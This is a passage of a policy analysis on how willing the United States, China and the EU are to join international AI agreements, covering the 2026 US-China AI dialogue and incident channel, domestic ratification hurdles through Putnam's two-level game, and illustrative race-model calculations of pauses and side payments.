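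At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and the EU signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, both the United States and China signed the closing declaration. The American signature should hardly affect an estimate of American willingness, because the declaration contained only voluntary measures and Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A simple count of signatures would miss this and record a change in the American position.

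The strongest act in the American record is the Biden administration's signing of a binding convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The United States and the EU both signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China has not signed. The Trump administration has since taken a very different view of international rules, so the signature is poor evidence of what the United States would accept now. The convention would be a weak guide to frontier agreements even if all three parties had ratified it, because it exempts national security and lets states choose how they deal with private companies.

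Military AI followed a similar course. The United States, but not China, endorsed the outcome of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military use of AI. Neither signed at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, although Germany and France did. An analyst should therefore give less weight to acts by a previous government, and less still if its party is unlikely to return to power before the agreement takes effect.

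The American refusal to support the United Nations panel on AI concerned the forum. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI and have no authority over any company. China and European governments voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. (The EU has no vote in the Assembly, so its column has to rely on its member states.) The American delegation objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Because the panel would have placed almost no burden on American laboratories, the vote is better evidence of Washington's attitude to the UN than of its attitude to sharing evidence on AI.

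Recording the forum separately would have improved a forecast made in early 2026. By then the current US administration had refused the Paris text, the UN panel and the military text, so someone counting refusals would have predicted that it would refuse an incident channel too. In September it agreed to one with China. A coder who had noticed that all three refusals involved large groups of countries could have judged a bilateral deal possible. This is only one case, and the pattern is easier to spot in hindsight.

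China has the opposite preference about forums, but it is more flexible. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement with Washington reflected American thinking, since China had until then favoured a broader multilateral approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency Sputnik. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* adds that he also called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway". China thus accepted a forum it does not consider the best, which is slightly stronger evidence of interest than another UN vote would be.

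### What the two governments say they want

American statements at the UN have become no more favourable to international rules. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about using AI to enforce a treaty on biological weapons. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Trump used part of his address on 22 September 2026 to propose renaming the technology "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" could make people think that something was not real.

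Xi Jinping had set out a different programme at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He warned of "new historical injustices" if some countries were left without the technology, and compared the right way to develop AI to a symphony played by many countries. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

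Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and the reporter at the September 2026 briefing described it as recently founded. Founding an organisation takes more effort than giving a speech, so it is stronger evidence that China wants influence over global AI governance, but it is not evidence that China would accept limits on its own laboratories. The proposals in Xi's speech concern who gets access to AI, and they would create users for Chinese open models.

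The foreign ministry took the same position in November, when the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. According to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups. Beijing would probably raise this objection to an agreement that began as an American-led club before considering its content.

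Neither the United States nor China has offered to restrict its own frontier developers, which is the commitment that matters most for a demanding agreement. On this point they are closer than their speeches suggest, although Washington opposes international regulation and Beijing calls for more international governance. A model that turned speeches directly into willingness would score China far above the United States, and much of that difference would come from proposals that require nothing of Chinese laboratories.

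### The September agreement in two accounts

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel. Xi arrived on 23 September and said at the welcoming ceremony that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In his talks with Trump, he said that they should combine their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Global Times, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action*, 2026). The latter remark may have been an indirect complaint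 about American export controls.

The two governments then published separate summaries of the outcome. The American one came out late on 25 September, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Beijing did not immediately comment. The table compares the American wording, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

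| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
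| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Military crisis communication | No mention | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that officials from both governments probably agreed on the wording. That makes these two commitments more credible than items that only one government mentions. The difference in terminology could still cause trouble. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. Under the narrower meaning, a government could claim that it did not need to report an incident with an ordinary AI agent.

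Neither summary defines an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, VOA reports. The consultant Paul Triolo regards an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country as a likely trigger. Many such break-ins would not cause the serious harm Chan describes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has much less reason to report an attack it ordered.

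EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would operate the channel or what either government should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes the situation the channel is meant to handle, in which AI agents from one country enter sensitive infrastructure in the other and it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack. A phone call would help only if the other side believed the caller. Triolo points out that the channel's durability will also depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

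The AI commitments are limited evidence of willingness because they were part of a package that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Either government might have accepted the AI items to get something else. Leaders also tend to choose summit topics on which they can show results. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made this point about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Published outcomes therefore leave out most of what the parties refused in private.

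### What the November meetings added

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to cover subjects including pre-release testing and human control. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not mention them. A coder should enter them as American aims until a Chinese official confirms them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the Chinese state news agency. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

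The most specific result was the spoken understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced the next day. He gave two versions of it in the same interview. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), which would permit much more automation, including in target selection and smaller engagements. Without a written text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted. The understanding still shows that when both governments declined to sign a non-binding text on military AI in February, they were not rejecting all of its subject matter.

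Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He argued that the United States had to stay ahead because its own laboratories were its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump made a similar distinction when he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had just promised at APEC to oppose any measure that would control or stifle the technology. These remarks suggest that the US government will accept safety measures as long as they do not slow its companies down.

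Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. The race model partly supports this, because a wider gap lowers the frontrunner's cooperation threshold. But it also raises the laggard's threshold, so the same lead could make China harder to persuade. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

When a reporter asked on 8 October when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department, as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), later gave 27 November as the confirmed date, though it counts the September talks, chaired by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first round. It also places the preparations within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives the dialogue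 senior sponsors but exposes it to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, its future would probably depend on another meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In November, China also agreed with Australia to set up talks on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Since China has agreed to discuss AI safety with a country that is not a rival in frontier development, its agreement to do so with the United States is weak evidence that it would accept anything more demanding. The incident channel is better evidence, because using it would mean admitting a failure to a rival.

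### How far each party has gone

The completed table uses the kinds of agreement described earlier, with rows for general principles, scientific assessment and military AI. It also includes the EU's membership of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024.

| Kind of agreement | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Refused Paris text, February 2025; signed New Delhi text, February 2026 | Signed both | Signed Paris text, February 2025 |
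| Scientific assessment | Voted against appointing the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted in favour | European governments voted in favour |
| Incident notification | Agreed to a channel with China, September 2026 | Agreed to a channel with the United States, September 2026 | Not part of the US-China channel |
| Exchange of safety information | Agreed to a dialogue with China, September 2026 | Agreed to dialogues with the United States, September 2026, and Australia, November 2026 | Joined the network of safety institutes, 2024 |
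| Rules for military AI | Did not sign summit text, February 2026; announced spoken understanding with China, November 2026 | Did not sign summit text, February 2026; party to the understanding, on the American account | Germany and France signed summit text, February 2026 |
| Common standards | Signed Council of Europe convention under Biden, September 2024 | Has not signed the convention | Signed the convention, September 2024 |
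| Limits verified by inspection | No commitment; opposes measures that "control or stifle" AI | No commitment; opposes limits on catching up | No commitment |

The United States has accepted, at most, a bilateral channel and an exchange of views. It rejects any arrangement that would give an international body a say over American companies. Its record under Trump does not show whether it would accept a stricter agreement with China alone, because no government has formally offered one.

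China will join almost any forum, including some it did not design, but it stops short of letting outsiders inspect its laboratories or restrict their progress. Its votes for UN bodies are weak evidence that it would accept inspection, because none of those bodies has either power.

The EU has made the strongest formal commitment of the three by signing a binding convention. But it has no frontier developer, so it would lose less than the United States or China from a limit on frontier development. Its signatures are therefore weaker evidence of willingness than its domestic law, which also imposes costs on European companies.

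The next evidence worth adding for Washington and Beijing would be a written definition of an incident or the names of the offices at each end of the channel. An alert from one government about a failure in its own country's systems would be stronger evidence than either, because that government could easily have stayed silent to avoid embarrassment.

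## Finding who must consent inside the United States, China and the European Union

A president may sign an agreement that the legislature rejects, and a government that ratifies one may be unable to make its provinces or companies comply. A table of votes and signatures doesn't show these divisions because it treats each party as a single actor. An estimate of buy-in therefore needs to list who can block an agreement at home, what they want, and how good the evidence about them is.

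### Putnam's two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes an international negotiation as two games that a leader plays at once. At Level I, negotiators try to reach a deal with other countries. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratify" for any decision that an agreement needs at home, with or without a formal vote. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund.

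A win-set is the set of all deals that the constituents would accept if the only alternative were no agreement. Negotiators can succeed only if the parties' win-sets overlap. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how many data centre inspections each must accept a year. The Senate would accept a minimum of 10 and China's leaders a maximum of 30 (illustrative numbers), so any number from 10 to 30 would work. If the Senate raises its minimum to 25, the American negotiator can truthfully say that 20 is impossible, and any deal will fall between 25 and 30. If the Senate raises it to 35, no deal is possible. A narrow win-set strengthens a negotiator but makes failure more likely. In the 1970s, the US Secretary of State used this leverage when he warned Panama several times that a new canal treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

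Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is the cheating that occurs in a prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a government means to keep its word but cannot get the necessary consent at home. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Inspections and penalties can deter voluntary defection but do little to prevent the involuntary kind.

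The size of a win-set depends on voting rules, on how negotiators behave, and on how much constituents would lose without an agreement. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail.

Disagreement at home can give a negotiator more options. In an example adapted from Putnam, one version of an AI agreement keeps company data secret and another publishes it. If 45% of constituents would accept only the secret version, 45% only the public one, and 10% either, each version beats no agreement by 55% to 45%. If 90% would accept only the secret version, the negotiator has just one option.

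A minority at home can also use foreign pressure to get what it already wanted. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. Factions in both governments favoured these policies but had been losing the argument. The US-China incident channel might work the same way, since it gives a new argument to American legislators who want to require companies to report serious AI failures.

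### United States: the Senate and the president

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always defeat one. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need votes from both parties.

Presidents often bypass the Senate by making an executive agreement on their own authority, but a successor can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal without submitting either to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump left both. Ratified treaties are somewhat safer, although George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Congress usually approves trade deals by passing a law, which needs a simple majority in each house. In 1974 it guaranteed such deals a yes-or-no vote because other governments were wary of making deals that it might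 rewrite. An AI agreement could use the same procedure if Congress first passed a law allowing it.

The choice of route affects the side payments an agreement requires as well as its chances. Putnam points out that a party that doubts its partner's ability to ratify will demand larger side payments than if ratification were certain. It also has an incentive to exaggerate its doubts.

The president is currently a more immediate obstacle than the Senate. At a White House event in September 2026, Trump said the contest over superintelligence would have "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. He has also dismissed people who call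 for slower development as "negative forces".

But his administration does intervene in the industry. It banned the AI company Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and in June forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Trump's objection may therefore be to permanent rules that bind the White House as well as the companies. An agreement that let the president decide whether to halt a model would probably have a better chance than one that gave that decision to a licensing agency or an international body.

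Trump's reputation for opposing regulation could help if he ever decided to support an international AI agreement. Political scientists have long debated whether hawkish leaders can make peace with a rival more easily, as Richard Nixon did with China. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) applies this question to arms control. It accepts that hawks and doves face different obstacles, but finds that dovish presidents can overcome theirs, for example by making deals with other members of the political elite. By this reasoning, Trump could win over sceptical senators with fewer concessions than a president known for favouring regulation.

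The administration is not fully united either. Bessent has voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but later played them down and said all officials would follow the president's instructions, The Straits Times reports. Such differences matter for any bargain that offers China chips in exchange for restraint, because the Commerce Department writes the export rules.

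### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the safeguards, and a committee of the company's board oversees the whole process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

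Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a report to the US government or a foreign one.

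Supporters of regulation can point to a sentence stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories and officials already interpret the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is fairly good evidence that leading American developers would tolerate outside audits they arrange themselves, but weak evidence that they would accept audits under a treaty, where refusing to cooperate would have consequences.

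### American developers

Developers have no vote on a treaty, but they hold the information that most agreements need, and they lobby the people who do vote. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold) treats companies as players separate from governments. In its framework, a company facing a new rule can comply, move the affected activity to a more lenient country or leave the market. A company that moves can share its gains with the new host country, which then has a reason to keep its rules weak. But companies may support common international rules when conflicting national ones become expensive. Their consent therefore depends on whether an agreement would bind their competitors too.

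Amodei argued for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it can take alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

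Anthropic followed the essay with a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House of Representatives. The draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

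A company can also have competing aims. Basu notes that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a share sale, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Once such a company has public shareholders, a pause could cost them a great deal of money, even if its chief executive supports it. A company in a trust dilemma would be expected to call for a collective slowdown without slowing down alone, but a company that only wanted credit for being concerned would behave in much the same way.

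### Congress and the public

In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, Solender writes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Support from both parties is a good sign for an agreement that needs 67 Senate votes.

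Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further, with bills to ban superintelligence permanently. The House version would also pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department is ready to oversee it. The bills call for international agreements to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The legislation was still in committee in November.

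A framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, fits the existing US-China agreement better. It would require developers to report dangerous failures and would set up a secure line to China modelled on the Cold War hotline with Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If it became law, it would supply the domestic reporting that the incident channel lacks. But senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing any comprehensive package. So far there is evidence that members of Congress are concerned, but not that 67 senators would vote for any measure. A senator who supports a domestic duty of care may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into an American data centre.

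Polls suggest that most Americans prefer caution on AI when asked to weigh it against speed. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention China, treaties or inspections, so the result does not show how voters would react if a senator's opponent said an agreement favoured China.

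The survey also predates the AI security incidents of 2026. By October, voters were becoming more anxious about AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In Putnam's account, politicisation often makes ratification harder because it activates people who are less worried about having no deal, as it did over the Panama Canal. But voters newly active on AI may be more worried about having no deal than the companies that already lobby Congress, in which case public attention would make ratification easier.

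### China: leaders, ministries and local officials

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies China's treaties, but it is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leadership supports. The leadership's consent therefore matters most at the signing stage. It wants to keep control of AI at home and remain free to catch up with the United States. Putnam would expect this concentration of power to make agreement easier but weaken China's bargaining position, because diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic opponents would block a concession.

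Carrying out an agreement involves more people. No single Chinese body leads on AI, so the incident channel could fail simply because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies each expected another to send the alert. These agencies rarely disagree in public, so outsiders know much less about their preferences than about those of American senators.

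Chinese developers have less power to resist. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to follow binding rules, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules show that the Chinese government can impose burdens on its companies, which the US government has been reluctant to do. But the rules deal mainly with content and users, so they are weak evidence that China would limit the training of powerful models. The Chinese government also enforces them itself, whereas a treaty with inspections would give foreigners a role.

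Several treaty proposals assume that each country will have a regulator free from political control. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would give independent national agencies the power to stop training runs and revoke licences. Critics argue that no such agency could exist in China. Party leaders set the priorities, and regulators tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow those priorities. A regulator under pressure might first overlook one unreported training run and eventually protect a laboratory that the leadership wanted to succeed.

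Local governments are also a weak point, because their officials benefit from investment and growth. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A city that hosts a large AI laboratory or data centre would have similar reasons to delay an inspection. In Putnam's terms this would be involuntary defection, since the leadership might want to comply, but a foreign government would find it hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating.

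The main reply is that a regulator can be competent without being independent. China's civil nuclear regulators work inside ministries led by the Party, yet they have a good reputation for safety and cooperate with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On this view, a treaty should set obligations that outsiders can check, such as declaring the location of large data centres, and should not depend on the enforcer being independent.

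This reply is persuasive for the compliance stage. The Hebei case also supports it, because inspection from outside the province worked where local enforcement had not. The nuclear comparison is limited, however, because China admits IAEA inspectors only to civil facilities it has listed, and its weapons programme is excluded. If Beijing regards frontier AI as a strategic asset, the weapons programme may be the relevant precedent. Checkable obligations would make Chinese promises more credible, but the leadership would still have to agree to the checks.

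China's incentives may also change after ratification. A country that relies on foreign chips has more to lose from being caught breaking an agreement than one that makes its own. Bessent has linked China's low demand for H200 chips to its effort to build its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, the threat of being cut off from foreign chips will give Beijing less reason to stay in an agreement.

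### European Union: 27 governments and a parliament

Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the European Commission usually recommends and conducts negotiations. The Council, in which ministers represent the 27 member states, authorises the talks and later decides whether to sign and conclude the agreement. It normally needs a qualified majority, which means 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a decision. Some subjects, including most foreign and security policy, require unanimity.

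The European Parliament must also consent when an agreement covers a field in which it shares legislative power with the Council, as it does for the AI Act. In 2012 it refused consent to the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39, after the EU and most of its members had signed. Before an agreement takes effect, any member state or EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the EU treaties. If the court finds that it isn't, the agreement can't take effect unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties.

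In the EU, who ratifies an international agreement depends on who has the legal power to act, known as competence. Only the EU can conclude an agreement that would affect common rules it has already adopted. An agreement on standards for general-purpose models could fall into this category because the AI Act already covers these models. If an agreement also includes matters that belong to the member states, it is "mixed", and each state normally ratifies it too. In October 2016, opposition from the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Putnam noted a similar pattern in the 1980s, when changes to the common farm policy needed the approval of every government in the Council, and each government first had to win support at home.

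National security is the most likely reason for an AI agreement to become mixed. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU could therefore join an agreement on safety tests for commercial models far more easily than one that sent inspectors to a military data centre.

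The European institutions also worry about competitiveness. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The deadlines moved from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This is stronger evidence of concern about competitiveness than a speech, because the Council and Parliament changed binding law. But the postponement may also have been a response to delays in the technical standards that companies needed. It applied to how businesses use AI, not to the duties on developers of general-purpose models, so it is only indirect evidence of how the EU would treat a frontier agreement.

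European companies have also influenced the rules. Lancieri and colleagues cite the French developer Mistral, which has partly succeeded in steering European regulation towards its own interests. Bayer's opinion article *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025) observed that the AI Act appeared to be losing support even among EU officials. She proposes giving leading AI companies a formal place in a global organisation to make their lobbying open and accountable, while governments keep a veto over the organisation's basic standards. This would reveal the companies' objections earlier, but it could also give them another chance to block an agreement.

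### The same agreement with one actor or several

The base case of the race model shows how much the answer can depend on who counts as an actor. As before, its inputs are illustrative. The winner takes all (W = 1), racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, and the frontrunner, here the United States, has a 62% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With these inputs, the benefit to the frontrunner of a joint pause over a joint race is

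(1 − s)(P + C) = 0.15 × (0.62 + C)

Pausing together removes a 15% risk of suffering the harm C and losing a prize that the frontrunner would otherwise win with probability P. Suppose senators disagree about C, and voting for a treaty does them political damage, for example by angering a donor or an employer in their state. A senator votes yes if the benefit of pausing exceeds this damage. The figures for political damage are also illustrative and use the same unit, the value of winning safely.

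| Group | Senators | C | Benefit of joint pause | Political cost | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 55 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Undecided | 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | No |
| Unworried | 25 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | No |
| Average of all senators | 100 | 1.98 | 0.39 | 0.25 | Would vote yes |

A model that treats the United States as one actor with average views predicts that it will join, because the benefit of 0.39 exceeds the cost of 0.25. But the treaty gets only 55 votes in the Senate, 12 short of the 67 it needs. Those 55 votes would be enough in the Senate if Congress had agreed to use the trade procedure instead.

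The split also changes which side payment works. A benefit worth 0.06 to each of 12 undecided senators, perhaps a research centre in their states, would get the treaty ratified. Giving the same benefit to the worried senators would change nothing, because they already support the treaty. Putnam likewise values a side payment by how much it raises the chance of ratification rather than how much it adds to the country's total income. China would therefore do better to offer something undecided senators want than a larger concession spread across the whole American economy.

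A president who cannot get 67 Senate votes for a treaty might sign an executive agreement instead, and China would then have to guess whether the next president would keep it. When both states put C at 3, China should pause only if it thinks the United States is at least 63% likely to pause. If China sees a 40% chance that a successor will abandon the agreement, it can put the chance of a US pause at only 60%, so it races even though both current leaders want a pause. This somewhat overstates the problem, because each state chooses only once in the model, while in reality China could pause now and resume if the United States left.

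Doubts about Chinese enforcement matter less in this example. The United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 34% likely to do the same. If the Chinese leadership is 80% likely to keep its promise and has a 70% chance of making laboratories and local officials obey, the overall chance that China pauses is 56%, well above the threshold. This result depends on the assumed lead and level of fear, and American senators might demand far more certainty. But it suggests that analysts who study only the independence of Chinese regulators may overlook a larger weakness on the American side.

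### Likely blockers for each kind of agreement

The table names the actor most likely to stop each kind of agreement, at whichever stage the difficulty would probably arise.

| Kind of agreement | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Congress, if it passes no law requiring companies to report | Ministries and agencies, if none takes the lead | National governments, when an incident involves their security services |
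| Exchange of safety information | Developers, which hold the results for unreleased models | Party leadership, if the information reveals how far behind its laboratories are | National governments, for classified information |
| Common standards or certification | The president, if an outside body gets a say over American companies | Party leadership, for the same reason | A blocking minority in the Council, if the rules seem to harm competitiveness |
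| Limits verified by inspection | The president, then any 34 senators | Party leadership, then local officials at the compliance stage | Any national parliament, if the agreement is mixed |

The evidence is best for the US president, who has opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, although he has said that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. The Chinese column relies much more on inference, particularly for the ministries. The EU's legal powers are clear, but nobody has yet tested them on an agreement that limits AI development.

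## Choosing incentives and counting what each costs the other parties

When a government or one of its domestic blockers rejects an agreement, the other parties can offer something in return for support. Some offers increase the parties' combined benefits, as when two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. Others mainly move an advantage from one rival to another. For example, a shipment of chips that helps Chinese laboratories catch up reduces the American lead, so it can persuade Beijing but lose the support of the White House or of 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty.

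### When relative gains block a deal

Relative gains are what a party gains compared with its rival, as distinct from what it gains in total. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states turn down profitable deals when a rival would profit more and could use the difference against them later. In slightly changed notation, his formula for a state's utility is

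U = V − k(R − V)

V is the state's own payoff, R is the rival's, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. A state therefore accepts a deal only if the rival's gain is less than (1 + k)/k times its own. At k = 0.5 the rival may gain up to three times as much, and at k = 2 up to one and a half times as much. A side payment of t lowers V and raises R, so the giver's utility falls by (1 + 2k)t.

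In a 1991 article, Duncan Snidal showed that concern about unequal gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a good deal falls behind all those that accept one. This gives little reassurance about frontier AI, where the race is close to a two-state contest. Another 1991 article, by Robert Powell, traced the concern to the possibility of war. Unequal gains are dangerous if a rival could use them to attack without heavy losses, but a state can accept them if war would be ruinous for both sides. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China ruinous for both today. However, a government that expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage believes that one of them may soon be able to attack the other without heavy losses.

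In the base case of the race model, whose inputs are illustrative, relative gains do not block the pause itself. At C = 3, moving from a joint race to a joint pause is worth 0.54 to the frontrunner and 0.51 to the laggard. A side payment of 0.05 changes these gains to 0.49 and 0.56. The frontrunner would reject that deal in favour of a joint race only if k were above about 7.8. (Even this may overstate the concern, because a W of 1 already counts the rival's victory as a total loss.)

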